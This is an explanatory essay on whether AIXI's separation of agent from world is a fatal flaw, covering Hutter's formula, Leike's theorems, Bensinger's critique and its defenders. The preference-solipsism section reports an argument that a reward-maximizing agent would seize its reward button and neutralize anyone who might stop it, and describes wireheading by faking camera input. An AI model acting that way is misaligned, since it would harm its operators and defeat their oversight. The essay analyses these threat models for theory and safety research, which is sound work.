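# The dispute over whether AIXI's separation of agent and world is a fatal flaw

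## AIXI and the boundary between agent and world

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown environment and acts to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. It combines Solomonoff induction, a general method for predicting sequences that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, with sequential decision theory, which covers how to plan when the probabilities of the environment are known. No computer can run AIXI, even with unlimited time, but it is of interest as an exact description of what an ideal learner would do.

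AIXI's definition places the agent outside its environment. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations and rewards from it, and nothing else passes between them. This assumption is usually called Cartesian dualism, after Descartes' separation of mind from body. Real machines are made of the same matter as their surroundings, which can damage them, copy them or switch them off.

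Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argued that dualism makes AIXI the wrong foundation for a theory of intelligence. Researchers in universal AI, the field built on Hutter's work, answered that the separation is a harmless idealization, or that extensions of the model can repair it. The two groups overlap. Jan Leike, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter, worked on one of the repairs with Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI.

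### The interaction cycle

In each cycle $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy maps every possible history to a next action, and an environment maps every history and action to a next percept, possibly with probabilities. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

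In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) draws the same cycle as two Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One machine is the agent, which writes actions on one shared tape and reads percepts from another, and the other machine is the environment. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other can neither read nor write. These private tapes are the most literal form of the dualist boundary, because the environment can send the agent any percepts but cannot change its working memory.

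### The universal distribution and the environment mixture

Solomonoff's starting point is a universal Turing machine $U$, one that can run any program. Suppose that coin flips supply the program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$. The universal distribution gives a string $x$ the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

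Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the star stands for any continuation. Short programs dominate the sum, so simple explanations get most of the weight, but every program that fits the data gets some.

$M$ is a semimeasure, which means that the probabilities it gives to a string's continuations can sum to less than the probability of the string itself. This happens because some programs print a few symbols and then halt or loop forever, adding weight to what they have printed but not to any continuation. If $M$ gives a string 0.10 and its two continuations 0.06 and 0.03, the missing 0.01 is the probability that the sequence ends there. For an agent's percepts, one could read this gap as the end of the environment or as the agent's death. Leike and Hutter (2015) mention both readings in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* and say that their results don't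 depend on the choice.

An environment that responds to actions needs a modified distribution. Hutter hands each program the actions as a second input:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The expression on the left is the weight of percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent performs actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. A program must print the percept of cycle $t$ before it reads any action after cycle $t$, so later actions cannot influence earlier percepts. The actions are a free input that programs do not have to print, and $\xi$ assigns them no probability. Leike and Hutter warn against reading $\xi$ as a joint distribution over actions and percepts.

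Much of the dispute comes from this small choice of notation. Under $\xi$, an action is never evidence about what kind of world the agent is in. When the agent turns left, every program keeps its weight, and only the percept that follows can change the weights. This is right for an agent that chooses from outside the world. But a physical agent's actions have causes inside the world, so a hypothesis about the whole world would have to account for them too. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called joint AIXI that accounts for actions by predicting them together with percepts, as one sequence under the universal distribution.

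### The formula, term by term

AIXI fits on one line, as Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, points out, with the caution that nobody should expect to grasp its full meaning from so compact a form. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles, the action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

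The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the environment mixture. It adds up the simplicity weights of all programs $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The actions and percepts before cycle $k$ have already happened, so the condition under the sum excludes any program that contradicts them, and all of AIXI's learning happens this way. The square brackets contain the rewards from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life.

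Sums and maxima alternate to the left of the bracket. Each sum averages over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and each maximum picks the best action for the cycle, given everything that would have arrived by then. They must be in chronological order because a later action may depend on an earlier percept. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, but it assumes a hostile reply, whereas AIXI takes a weighted average. The "arg max" returns the best first action rather than its expected reward.

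An example with two programs shows how AIXI works. Suppose the agent acts for two cycles and chooses between a left and a right lever in each. The left lever always gives 3 points. The right lever gives nothing under program A, which is 3 bits long, and 10 points under program B, which is 5 bits long. The programs' prior weights are $2^{-3}=1/8$ and $2^{-5}=1/32$, or 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling them to sum to one.

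With only one cycle, the agent should pull the left lever for 3 points, since the right lever's expected reward is 0.2 × 10 = 2. With two cycles, pulling left first teaches the agent nothing, so it pulls left again and collects 6 in total. If it pulls right first, it learns what the right lever gives. With weight 0.8 it gets nothing and switches to the left lever for 3, and with weight 0.2 it gets 10 twice. The expected total is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.4, so AIXI pulls right first.

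Suppose that nothing comes out. Program B had predicted 10 points, so it drops out of the sum, program A's share rises from 0.8 to 1, and the agent pulls left in its last cycle. The pull itself had not changed the four-to-one ratio between the programs. AIXI needed no separate rule for experimenting, because the alternating sums and maxima already include the value of what it might learn. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 survey, describes this as an implicit solution to the trade-off between exploring and exploiting.

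### What the theorems guarantee

The results for prediction are strong. According to the bounds that Leike collects, if a program $p$ generates an infinite sequence, a predictor that always guesses the likelier next symbol under $M$ makes at most about $1.4\,\ell(p)$ errors, so a 1,000-bit program can cause at most about 1,400. When the source is random but has computable probabilities, the predictor makes few more errors in expectation than one that knows those probabilities, and the excess grows no faster than the square root of the informed predictor's errors. Replacing the universal machine $U$ with another changes these bounds by a constant, which may be large, but the predictor still learns eventually.

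AIXI has a much weaker guarantee. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own policy converges to the correct value, but the theorem does not cover actions that AIXI never takes. An agent that underestimates the right lever may pull the left one forever, predict every payout correctly and never discover its mistake. A sequence predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. Leike and Hutter note that Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI does not approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. By definition, AIXI does achieve the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the universal weights.

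Leike and Hutter then showed that a bad choice of universal machine can make AIXI fail badly. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Giving this environment a weight of one half and the ordinary mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, for a small $\varepsilon$, still produces a legitimate universal mixture. While the agent obeys, both parts predict the same percepts, so no experience ever reduces its belief in the threat, and it expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ from deviating. AIXI with this "dogmatic prior" therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from it, on a scale where the best possible value is 1. With $\varepsilon$ at one thousandth, the rigged machine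 needs only ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The same paper proves that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some, which makes an earlier optimality theorem for AIXI trivial. Leike and Hutter call their rigged machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory criterion for a natural one, and they conclude that AIXI is a theory relative to the choice of machine. Dualism does not cause this failure, which occurs even when the agent really is separate from its world.

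### Uncomputability and AIXItl

The sum over programs in AIXI's formula has infinitely many terms, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print another symbol. A computer can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one that prints $x$, but it cannot tell how much weight remains to be added.

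AIXI's choices are even harder to compute. They require comparing the values of different actions, and the ranking of two close values can keep changing as the estimates improve. Leike proves that AIXI is not limit computable, which means that no algorithm can keep revising its guess and be sure to eventually settle on AIXI's action. Such an algorithm does exist for approximations that come within a fixed margin of AIXI's expected reward. AIXI is thus harder to compute than any of the environments it considers.

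To get around the problem, Hutter proposed AIXItl, a computable agent that chooses among policies with a maximum program length $l$ and a maximum computation time $t$ per cycle. Each policy proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl considers only policies with a formal proof that they never overestimate their reward, then follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter argues that AIXItl outperforms every agent within these limits, but it takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle. For programs of 100 bits, $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$. AIXItl therefore runs far longer than $t$ steps and falls outside the class of agents it outperforms. It also keeps AIXI's separation between agent and environment.

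### Three assumptions called dualism

Critics and defenders of AIXI use the word "dualism" for at least three different assumptions, so a reply to one may not address the others.

AIXI and its environment influence each other only through a fixed set of actions and a fixed set of percepts. Leike considers this accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or video games, but often false for agents in the real world, which are part of the environment and computed by it. He still restricts his thesis to the dualistic model because decision theory for physical agents was underdeveloped.

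AIXI is also absent from its own hypotheses. Its mixture contains only computable environments (strictly, environments whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below), and AIXI is not computable, so no program in the mixture can reproduce its behaviour. Leike argues that known physics is computable, which would put our universe among the environments AIXI can learn. But a universe with a working AIXI inside it would not be computable, and AIXI's convergence theorem would not apply to it. The missing condition is called a "grain of truth", which requires the prior to give positive weight to whatever is generating the history. Fallenstein, Taylor and others at MIRI later met this condition with reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

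The remaining assumption is that nothing overwrites the policy. Wyeth and Hutter define AIXI's dualism in these terms and compare the agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him. The assumption appears in the formula's maxima to the right of the first. When AIXI plans for cycle $k+1$ and beyond, it assumes that the same maximizer will still be choosing. The best-known objection to AIXI, the anvil problem, concerns this assumption. An agent that cannot represent its own destruction might drop an anvil on its own hardware.

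These assumptions can fail separately. An ordinary chess program is computable, so a computable model of the world can contain it, yet its designers give it a fixed interface. Reflective oracles allow the agent's hypotheses to include the agent itself, but it still exchanges actions and percepts through the same channels as AIXI. A robot's sensors and motors might work reliably for its whole life while a memory fault slowly changes its policy.

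### Three ways the flaw could be fatal

The word "fatal" is just as ambiguous, since AIXI has served as a definition, as a target for engineers and as a research programme.

AIXI is meant to define optimal behaviour. Hutter motivates it by imagining unlimited computing power. Chess would become trivial, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not, because nobody has stated precisely what problem the computer should solve. He proposes AIXI as such a statement. The flaw is fatal to AIXI as a definition if the formula selects the wrong action for an agent with a body. Hutter's example of surviving in nature is awkward for him here, because the environment can destroy the agent's memory along with everything else. The dogmatic prior also counts against AIXI as a definition, but for a different reason.

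Uncomputability alone does not disqualify AIXI as a blueprint for a machine, because engineers can approximate an ideal that they cannot build, and Hutter has called AIXI a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one approximation learned TicTacToe, Pacman and Kuhn poker without being told the rules. That result answers the complaint that universal AI is only a theory, but it is weak evidence about dualism, because the player in such games really is separate from the game. The harder cases are machines that can act on their own hardware, where a better approximation to AIXI might also reproduce its blind spots more faithfully.

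The flaw could also be fatal to AIXI as a starting point for research, which is largely a judgement about what work will be productive. AIXI might be the wrong definition of optimal behaviour for a physical agent and still be the best starting point for finding the right one. Wyeth and Hutter work on that assumption. They grant that a general AI would need to know that it is part of the universe, and they look for the most direct change to AIXI that would allow for this. AIXI's critics at MIRI doubted that any such change would be enough. They thought a reasoner also needs bridge hypotheses, which are revisable beliefs about which physical states correspond to its own experiences, whereas AIXI's percepts arrive on a tape that has no location in the world.

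## The case that the boundary is a fatal flaw

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that AIXI is an unsuitable ideal because it relies on Solomonoff induction. Rob Bensinger turned the argument into a series of blog posts between December 2013 and March 2014. According to a note under the first post, *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), Yudkowsky set out his ideas and answered questions on Facebook. Bensinger then organized the material and wrote drafts, on which Yudkowsky and others commented heavily. Yudkowsky and Bensinger used the term "naturalized induction" for the problem of how an ideal reasoner should make predictions when its own computations are processes in the world it is predicting.

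Most of the attack on AIXI is in Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for Yudkowsky and Bensinger, and "Xia", an invented defender of AIXI. Bensinger warns that Xia's opinions may differ from Hutter's. He also praises AIXI for bringing rigour to the discussion of general AI, so he objects to the problem AIXI solves, not the quality of its solution.

### Bridge hypotheses

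An agent that learns about a world needs a way to compare its model with its data. The model may contain atoms, while the data are patches of red and green. A bridge hypothesis is a belief about how the two correspond, and the agent can give it a probability and revise it like any other belief.

*Building Phenomenological Bridges* works through an example with an imaginary agent called Cai. At each moment Cai sees four colours, and so far it has seen these:

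| Moment | South | West | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan | yellow | yellow | magenta |
| 2 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 3 | cyan | yellow | cyan | magenta |
| 4 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |

Cai supposes that it is the central tile in a three-by-three grid of tiles that are each black, white or gray, and that its four colours come from the four tiles next to it. Cyan stands for black, yellow for white and magenta for gray. The northern patch is hard to explain because it turns cyan at moment 3 and then goes back to yellow.

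On Hypothesis A, the northern tile really turned black, which requires complicated physics. Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white tile and a gray one turns black, and a black tile between two white tiles turns white unless it touches a third white tile. On Hypothesis B, the only rule is that neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades. The northern tile only turned gray, and Cai sees northern grays as cyan.

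Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours but predict different colours to come. Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge and Hypothesis B the simpler physics, so Cai needs a policy for trading one kind of simplicity against the other. If Cai did not penalise complicated bridges, it could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some elaborate experience. If it insisted on the simplest possible bridge, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations.

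Bridges can also connect an agent's thoughts to its hardware. An AI that examined its own chips under a microscope might wonder whether a positive voltage corresponds to a 1 or a 0 in its memory. Humans had to discover that they think with their brains, which Aristotle thought cooled the blood. Designers could spare the AI this kind of discovery by giving it a bridge axiom, a rule it holds with certainty and never revises. Bensinger objects that the designers aren't certain of any such rule, and that the rule may stop being true when the hardware changes.

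A reasoner can also go wrong by recognizing too few differences between kinds of thing. Bensinger's example is TALE-SPIN, a 1976 program that wrote stories by inferring how characters would respond to problems. In one story, Henry Ant falls into a river near his friend Bill Bird, and gravity drowns. The programmers had encoded falling as gravity moving a character, much as one character might carry another, so gravity ended up in the river with Henry. Bill rescued Henry, but gravity drowned because the program treated it as a character that had no friends and could not swim. A dualist reasoner makes the opposite error by separating its thoughts from the physical world so strictly that no hypothesis can identify a thought with a physical state. Bensinger wants a reasoner that keeps data and world distinct but can still conclude that its data are part of the world.

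### The argument and its premises

Bensinger spreads the case against AIXI over several posts. Assembled, it runs as follows:

1. A machine that approximates AIXI is a physical object, and its surroundings can change its memory and reasoning without going through its sensors.
2. To act well, the machine must predict how such changes would affect what it later thinks and does.
3. It can predict this only if it can treat some physical states as its own experiences and computations, and can revise its beliefs about which states those are.
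4. AIXI cannot do this. One fixed rule ties its percepts to the output of an environment program, and its formula derives its future choices from the same maximization whatever that program contains.
5. More data or more computing power would not help, because the limitation lies in the prior and the formula that process the data.
6. A machine that approximated AIXI more closely would inherit the limitation.

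AIXI is therefore the wrong ideal to build toward, and the theory of induction needs a new starting point.

Hardly anyone disputes that computers are physical. The argument depends on the claims that an agent needs bridge hypotheses to foresee changes to itself and that no amount of data could make up for their absence. A defender can reply that good predictions of percepts are enough without bridge hypotheses, which is roughly what an AIXI specialist told Bensinger in response to the posts. Bensinger accepts that this would be a serious problem for his argument. In the comments under *The Problem with AIXI*, he writes that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

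### One fixed link

AIXI's formula links experience to the world through the equals sign under the last sum, which keeps only the programs that print exactly what AIXI perceives. AIXI is uncertain about which program is running, but never about how a program's output relates to its perceptions. If the program prints a 3, AIXI perceives a 3. Bensinger points out that AIXI cannot consider whether its sensation of "3" is really the string 000110100110 somewhere inside the sixth program on its list.

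But a program can do its own bridging before it prints anything. One program might simulate the physics of a whole planet, locate a particular camera, convert the camera's voltages into digits and print them. Another might simulate the same planet but read a different camera. As AIXI gathers evidence for one program over the other, it in effect revises a belief about where in the world its percepts come from. A commenter on the dialogue similarly said that a sequence predictor's hypotheses can model the entire universe, including states that don't contain the predictor. Another commenter imagined AIXI holding a magnifying glass in front of its camera, and said it would soon work out that the lens, not the world, had turned the picture upside down. The commenter then asked how a bridge hypothesis differs from another lens.

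Counting bits makes the objection more precise. Suppose a description of the laws of physics takes 1,000 bits and a bridge from physics to percepts takes another 200. A prior that added the two lengths would give the pair a weight of $2^{-1200}$. But a program that runs the physics and then applies the bridge is also about 1,200 bits long, so Solomonoff's distribution already gives it about that weight. For percepts, AIXI therefore has something that functions as a computable bridge hypothesis, which makes the charge of a rigid link weaker than it first sounds.

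The charge is stronger when it concerns AIXI's own thinking. Bensinger told one commenter that AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis but not every indexical one, that is, not every hypothesis about where in the world the reasoner is. A program may describe every transistor of the machine beneath the camera, but the formula cannot express the conclusion that this machine is the one doing the maximizing.

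Xia proposes to supply the missing information through the senses. A scanner would read each transistor of an AIXItl and write a 0 or a 1 on its input tape. Rob answers that the agent would learn to predict the scanner but would still plan as if its later choices followed from memories that nothing could corrupt. He is right about AIXI's formula, in which each action is chosen using the complete history. If a program predicts that the chips will lose part of that history, AIXI expects a different reading from the scanner, but it still expects to choose its later actions using the complete history.

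### Why unlimited computing power would not help

AIXI has unlimited computing power, so a lack of time can't excuse its errors. A lack of data would be a better excuse. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger separates errors caused by too little data from errors caused by a bad prior. A newborn who has never seen anything dangerous happen might drop an anvil on its own head, and so might a dualist, but experience would cure only the newborn. A machine with a distorted prior may never discover that anything is wrong. AIXI's claim to be a standard for induction depends on its erring only where its data are inadequate, so an error built into its prior would count against it as a definition. The dialogue calls the problem "structural, not a consequence of limited computational power or data".

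Faster hardware does not remove the difficulty for AIXItl. A bigger computer would allow higher limits $l$ and $t$ on the programs AIXItl considers, but AIXItl's own running time would rise with them, so it would never fit among those programs.

The argument cannot rest only on AIXI's absence from its own hypotheses. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* says in a footnote that no agent can explicitly represent itself in full, because it would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on without end. If every agent has this limit, the absence is not a special failing of AIXI. Xia adds that a brain can think about a galaxy, and that mathematicians routinely reason about uncomputable objects. A rough self-model might be all an agent needs to protect its memory.

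Xia's best argument is that AIXI's mixture already contains any naturalized reasoner that people manage to build, because that reasoner will be a computer program and the mixture contains every program. If the naturalized reasoner predicts better, AIXI will eventually favor it and use its predictions, so AIXI can't end up predicting worse. Rob replies that AIXI first has to pick out this program, and that it judges programs only by their length and their record on past percepts. For every program that treats the agent as a physical thing, he expects a simpler one that gives the same account of the past but predicts that the agent will continue whatever happens to it.

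Two programs that have predicted exactly the same data keep the ratio of weights they started with. If one is mistaken but ten bits shorter, AIXI gives it about a thousand times the other's weight for as long as their predictions agree. If they first disagree about an event that destroys the agent or wipes its memory, the evidence would come too late for the agent to use.

Whether the mistaken program is shorter is disputed. Bensinger argues that it is, because a program needs an extra instruction in order to halt. A commenter replied that the naturalistic program should be shorter, because a program that applies the same physics everywhere would need additional code to exempt one machine. Someone objected that every program in the mixture has to single out that machine anyway, because it must print the machine's percepts. The commenter answered that marking a machine's location is consistent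 with physics, whereas exempting the machine is not. Neither side proved anything about the lengths of programs that describe a realistic world, so the premise that data cannot help is still a conjecture. Leike and Hutter's result on dogmatic priors also gives some reason to expect that which program is shorter depends on the choice of universal machine.

### The twin argument

People learn a lot about themselves by watching other people. Rob imagines taking a hallucinogen he has never tried. He can study how the drug changes other people's brains, infer what they experience from what he knows of his own case, and use that to predict what he would experience. Each step depends on his belief that he is one mind among many.

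AIXI could predict the other brains at least as well as Rob can, since they are computable, but Rob denies that it could apply what it learned to itself. He takes the most favourable case, in which two physically identical AIXIs meet. Neither agent is in its own hypothesis space, so neither can fully model the other. Neither can directly infer anything about its own computations from its twin's.

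A commenter asked why the two agents could not at least partly recognize each other if they were put in a room together, each with a camera, a mirror, arms it could wiggle, and a smiley face that lit up whenever it received a reward. The reply was that AIXI would not learn about death from seeing its twin destroyed, because its own input would continue and the sight would be just another percept.

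The commenter replied with a stronger version, in which several AIXItls share a room and each can read the others' observations and rewards through a cable. After some years, the simplest program that prints all of these streams might produce the agent's own stream in the same way as the others'. If an anvil then fell on one of the machines, the others would read garbage from its cable, conclude that an anvil would turn their own input into garbage too, and avoid anvils.

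Solomonoff's prior supports the commenter's argument because it gives more weight to shorter programs. A program that describes the machinery once and reuses it for all ten streams is shorter than one that reuses it for nine and handles the tenth separately. AIXI could probably learn from a twin how damage to a machine affects its percepts, so Rob overstates his case to that extent.

Damage to memory is a harder case for AIXI. Suppose AIXI watches a magnet wipe its twin's memory and then sees the twin make a series of foolish choices. When AIXI plans for the time after a magnet has reached its own hardware, the formula still computes its later choices as wise ones, made using its whole history. At most, AIXI can predict that the world will garble its well-chosen actions before they take effect. Watching more twins would not change this, because the maxima over future actions are part of the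 formula and evidence can only change the weights of programs. Rob's argument does not settle whether garbled actions are a good enough substitute for a damaged mind.

### Preference solipsism

Bensinger also objects to AIXI's goals. Its reward is part of its percept, and the formula adds up nothing but rewards, so the rest of the world matters to AIXI only as a means of getting them. Bensinger calls this preference solipsism, meaning that all of the agent's final values concern its own state.

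Suppose a human operator presses a button to reward AIXI for useful work. AIXI looks for whatever best predicts its rewards, so it will eventually find that the button predicts them better than the work does, and that the circuit behind the button predicts them better still. Rob concludes that AIXI's best policy is to seize control of the button and neutralize anyone who might try to stop it.

Seizing the reward button would be a disaster for the operator, but it would not be a mistake by AIXI's own standard, because it brings in more reward. Dropping an anvil on its hardware would be a mistake by that standard, because it ends the rewards. If anyone erred in the case of the button, it was the people who used reward as a stand-in for what they wanted. Yudkowsky had called such behaviour "wireheading", after experiments in which researchers stimulated the brains of animals, but he came to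 think the word misleading. Unlike an addict, who may lose sight of other aims, AIXI never had any aim besides reward.

Preference solipsism does not follow from the premises about bridge hypotheses. AIXI can discover its reward circuit because the circuit is on the environment's side of the boundary, where any tampering shows up in AIXI's percepts. Bensinger himself says that an agent need not be a dualist to seize its rewards, and that some dualists would not do so.

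An amendment to the formula by Alex Mennen shows how the two problems come apart. In his response to the post *Universal agents and utility functions*, Mennen moves the rewards inside the sum over programs and replaces them with a utility function $u$ that can inspect the program itself:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}u(q,\,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

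An agent whose job is to keep a warehouse full could do the work or tape a photograph of a full warehouse over its camera. Both plans produce the same picture, so a reward based on the picture is the same for both. Under Mennen's formula, $u$ can depend on what the program says is in the warehouse, so the photograph earns nothing. Mennen claims that such an agent is in no danger of wireheading.

Anja, whose post Mennen was answering, replied that this works only if somebody can specify which programs contain a device that lets the agent fake its own inputs. Mennen thought this fairly straightforward, since AIXI considers both the honest program and its imitation. That is true of AIXI's beliefs, but $u$ still has to score each program correctly. The mixture contains every possible program, and most of them will not store the warehouse in any form that a designer foresaw. Mennen's variant therefore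 replaces a wrong goal that is easy to specify with one that may be right but that nobody knows how to specify. Bensinger thought the variant would make wireheading more tractable, but it keeps Solomonoff induction and the equals sign under the last sum, so his argument about bridge hypotheses applies to it unchanged.

### What the critics lacked

Near the end of the dialogue, Xia asks what Rob would replace AIXI with, and tells him that "let's be more naturalistic" is a bumper sticker, not an algorithm. Rob proposes bridge hypotheses. He wants the reasoner to look for the simplest lawful universe in which its data are likely to occur, whereas AIXI looks for the simplest program that would feed it those data. He admits that the proposal is still informal.

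Xia points out that Rob has not shown that a prior over simple universes and simple bridges gives better results, and that his alternative may have worse flaws that he can't yet see. Rob calls this a completely reasonable worry but denies that it makes AIXI any less flawed. Xia says it would not be much of a flaw if nobody could do better.

Rob's evidence that an agent can do better than AIXI is that humans do not drop anvils on their own heads, but this evidence is fairly weak. One commenter said his children would long ago have been maimed or killed by exactly this kind of mistake if their parents had not watched them. Adults have pain, inherited fears and years of supervision, any of which might explain their caution without bridge hypotheses. Human survival shows that physical reasoners can cope with having bodies, but not that they do so by the method Rob recommends or that an exact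 theory of that method exists.

Bensinger himself doubted the method. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), he calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward". Designers might penalize complexity in bridges too heavily or too lightly relative to complexity in physics, and Cai's two hypotheses show how much depends on that relative penalty. A scheme that suited one kind of brain might also fail when the agent expanded its visual system onto new hardware. The only possible alternative he knew of was updateless decision theory, in which an agent doesn't update its hypotheses at all, and he said he didn't understand it well enough to judge.

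The critics had not stated the problem formally either. Bensinger described the posts as a first pass, left the formal version for later, and listed how bridge hypotheses should work, even in principle, among the open problems. MIRI researchers took up the formal work in the following years. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published another attempt, called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in late 2021. Kosoy explains it in an episode of the podcast AXRP (2022).

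## The case that the boundary is a harmless idealization

AIXI's defenders have answered its critics in two ways. Some say that AIXI defines the best possible behaviour for a learner with unlimited computation, so nobody should fault it for leaving out the hazards of being a machine. Others say that AIXI already accounts for those hazards, because its mixture contains every computable way in which the world could interfere with it. These answers need separate tests, because AIXI could be a useful standard for comparing programs and still leave out something important, and it could cope with interference even if nobody wanted it as a standard.

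### AIXI as a yardstick

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) compares AIXI to two established principles, minimax and empirical risk minimization. A chess player following minimax chooses the move whose worst outcome is least bad. A learning program following empirical risk minimization chooses the rule that does best on its training examples. Both principles can take too much computation to follow exactly, but they give programmers something to approximate. On this view, AIXI does the same for agents in unknown environments.

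A working program supports the comparison. AIXI's formula considers every possible future, so with 4 actions and 10 percepts, looking 10 cycles ahead means examining $40^{10}$ futures, or about $10^{16}$. Veness and colleagues instead sample futures, concentrating on the promising ones. They also replace the sum over all programs with a mixture of much simpler models, which predict the next percept from recent history. AIXI's definition specified what both the sampling and the mixture had to approximate.

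Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes AIXI as a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm. Solomonoff made a similar claim for his own theory in 1997, writing that one can never know how far a computable predictor falls short of the ideal, but can often tell which of two predictors is closer. An AIXI researcher who commented anonymously on Bensinger's drafts was unsure whether approximating AIXI was the way to build a general AI, but still thought AIXI was a useful benchmark.

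None of this answers Bensinger's objection, which was to AIXI's dualism, not its uncomputability. A program with more computing time can get closer to AIXI's calculations, so the error from assuming unlimited computation shrinks as computers improve. The error from assuming that the agent is separate from the world doesn't shrink in this way, because a faster machine is still physical. It depends on how much the surroundings can affect the machine other than through its sensors, which is very little for a chess program on a server and a great deal for a robot that repairs itself.

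The average reward that AIXI maximizes, which Leike and Hutter call "Legg-Hutter intelligence", depends only on the policy, so it leaves out differences that an engineer might want to measure. Two robots with the same policy get the same score, even if one keeps its memory in a steel case and the other's memory fails in the rain.

Hutter has sometimes presented AIXI as more than a benchmark. In *Marcus Hutter*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that a single equation can describe intelligence and that Solomonoff's theory essentially solves the philosophical problem of induction. A general theory of intelligence has to cover animals and people, so it can't leave out bodies the way a benchmark for software can.

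### Humans and language models

Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on embeddedness failures, grants that AIXI is dualistic and finds this philosophically troubling, but he doubts that it puts AIXI at a special disadvantage. He notes that people survived for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from their bodies. He suggests that evolution must have patched the problem with devices such as pain, though apparently not very thoroughly. The standard training of language models doesn't address embeddedness either, yet many people expect agents based on them to reach general intelligence. Wyeth asks why small patches couldn't work for AIXI if roboticists can work around the difficulty in their own systems. He made these comparisons in a January 2025 defence whose original title he has since called a drastic overstatement.

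The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks, because a person's dualism need not affect what the person does. A medieval soldier who believed in an immortal soul still wore a helmet, and he knew that a jug of wine would muddle his thinking. AIXI's dualism, by contrast, is part of the formula that determines its actions. Wyeth partly anticipates this objection when he says that conscious belief may be the wrong level for discussing how humans reason.

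Language models are also a doubtful comparison because Wyeth thinks that a variant like joint AIXI may resemble language-model agents more closely than AIXI does. If so, their success would support that variant more than it supports AIXI. Still, his examples make it plausible that an agent can become very capable before anyone has a theory of embedded reasoning.

### Tampering as another environment

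An AIXI specialist who replied to Bensinger anonymously in 2014 went further and argued that AIXI needs no patch. The specialist imagines AIXI running on a fantastic chip inside a robot, with sensors, motors and a radio link that delivers rewards. Bensinger had claimed that AIXI cannot reason about modifications to the chip, and the specialist replied that it doesn't have to. If a modification amounts to a computable change in the robot's actions or sensor readings, the specialist argues, the robot is in another computable environment, and AIXI's mixture contains all of those. The specialist treats death the same way, as a fixed blank observation with a fixed reward.

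The reply gives an example in which any environment A is modified so that after step 718, choosing action $a_1$ has the effect of $a_2$. Suppose, for illustration, that $a_1$ stretches out the robot's left arm and earns 5 points, $a_2$ stretches out the right arm and earns 2, and $a_3$ keeps both arms still and earns 3. AIXI has learned these effects and rewards and chooses $a_1$ for 718 steps.

At step 719 it chooses $a_1$ again, but the right arm moves and AIXI gets 2 points. Its record still contains $a_1$. Every program in which $a_1$ would have moved the left arm drops out of the sum. In some of the remaining programs the fault lasts only one step, so AIXI may try $a_1$ again to test them. Once programs with a permanent fault have most of the weight, AIXI adapts to the crossed wire by switching to $a_3$, which earns 3 points per step, even though it has no concept of having wires.

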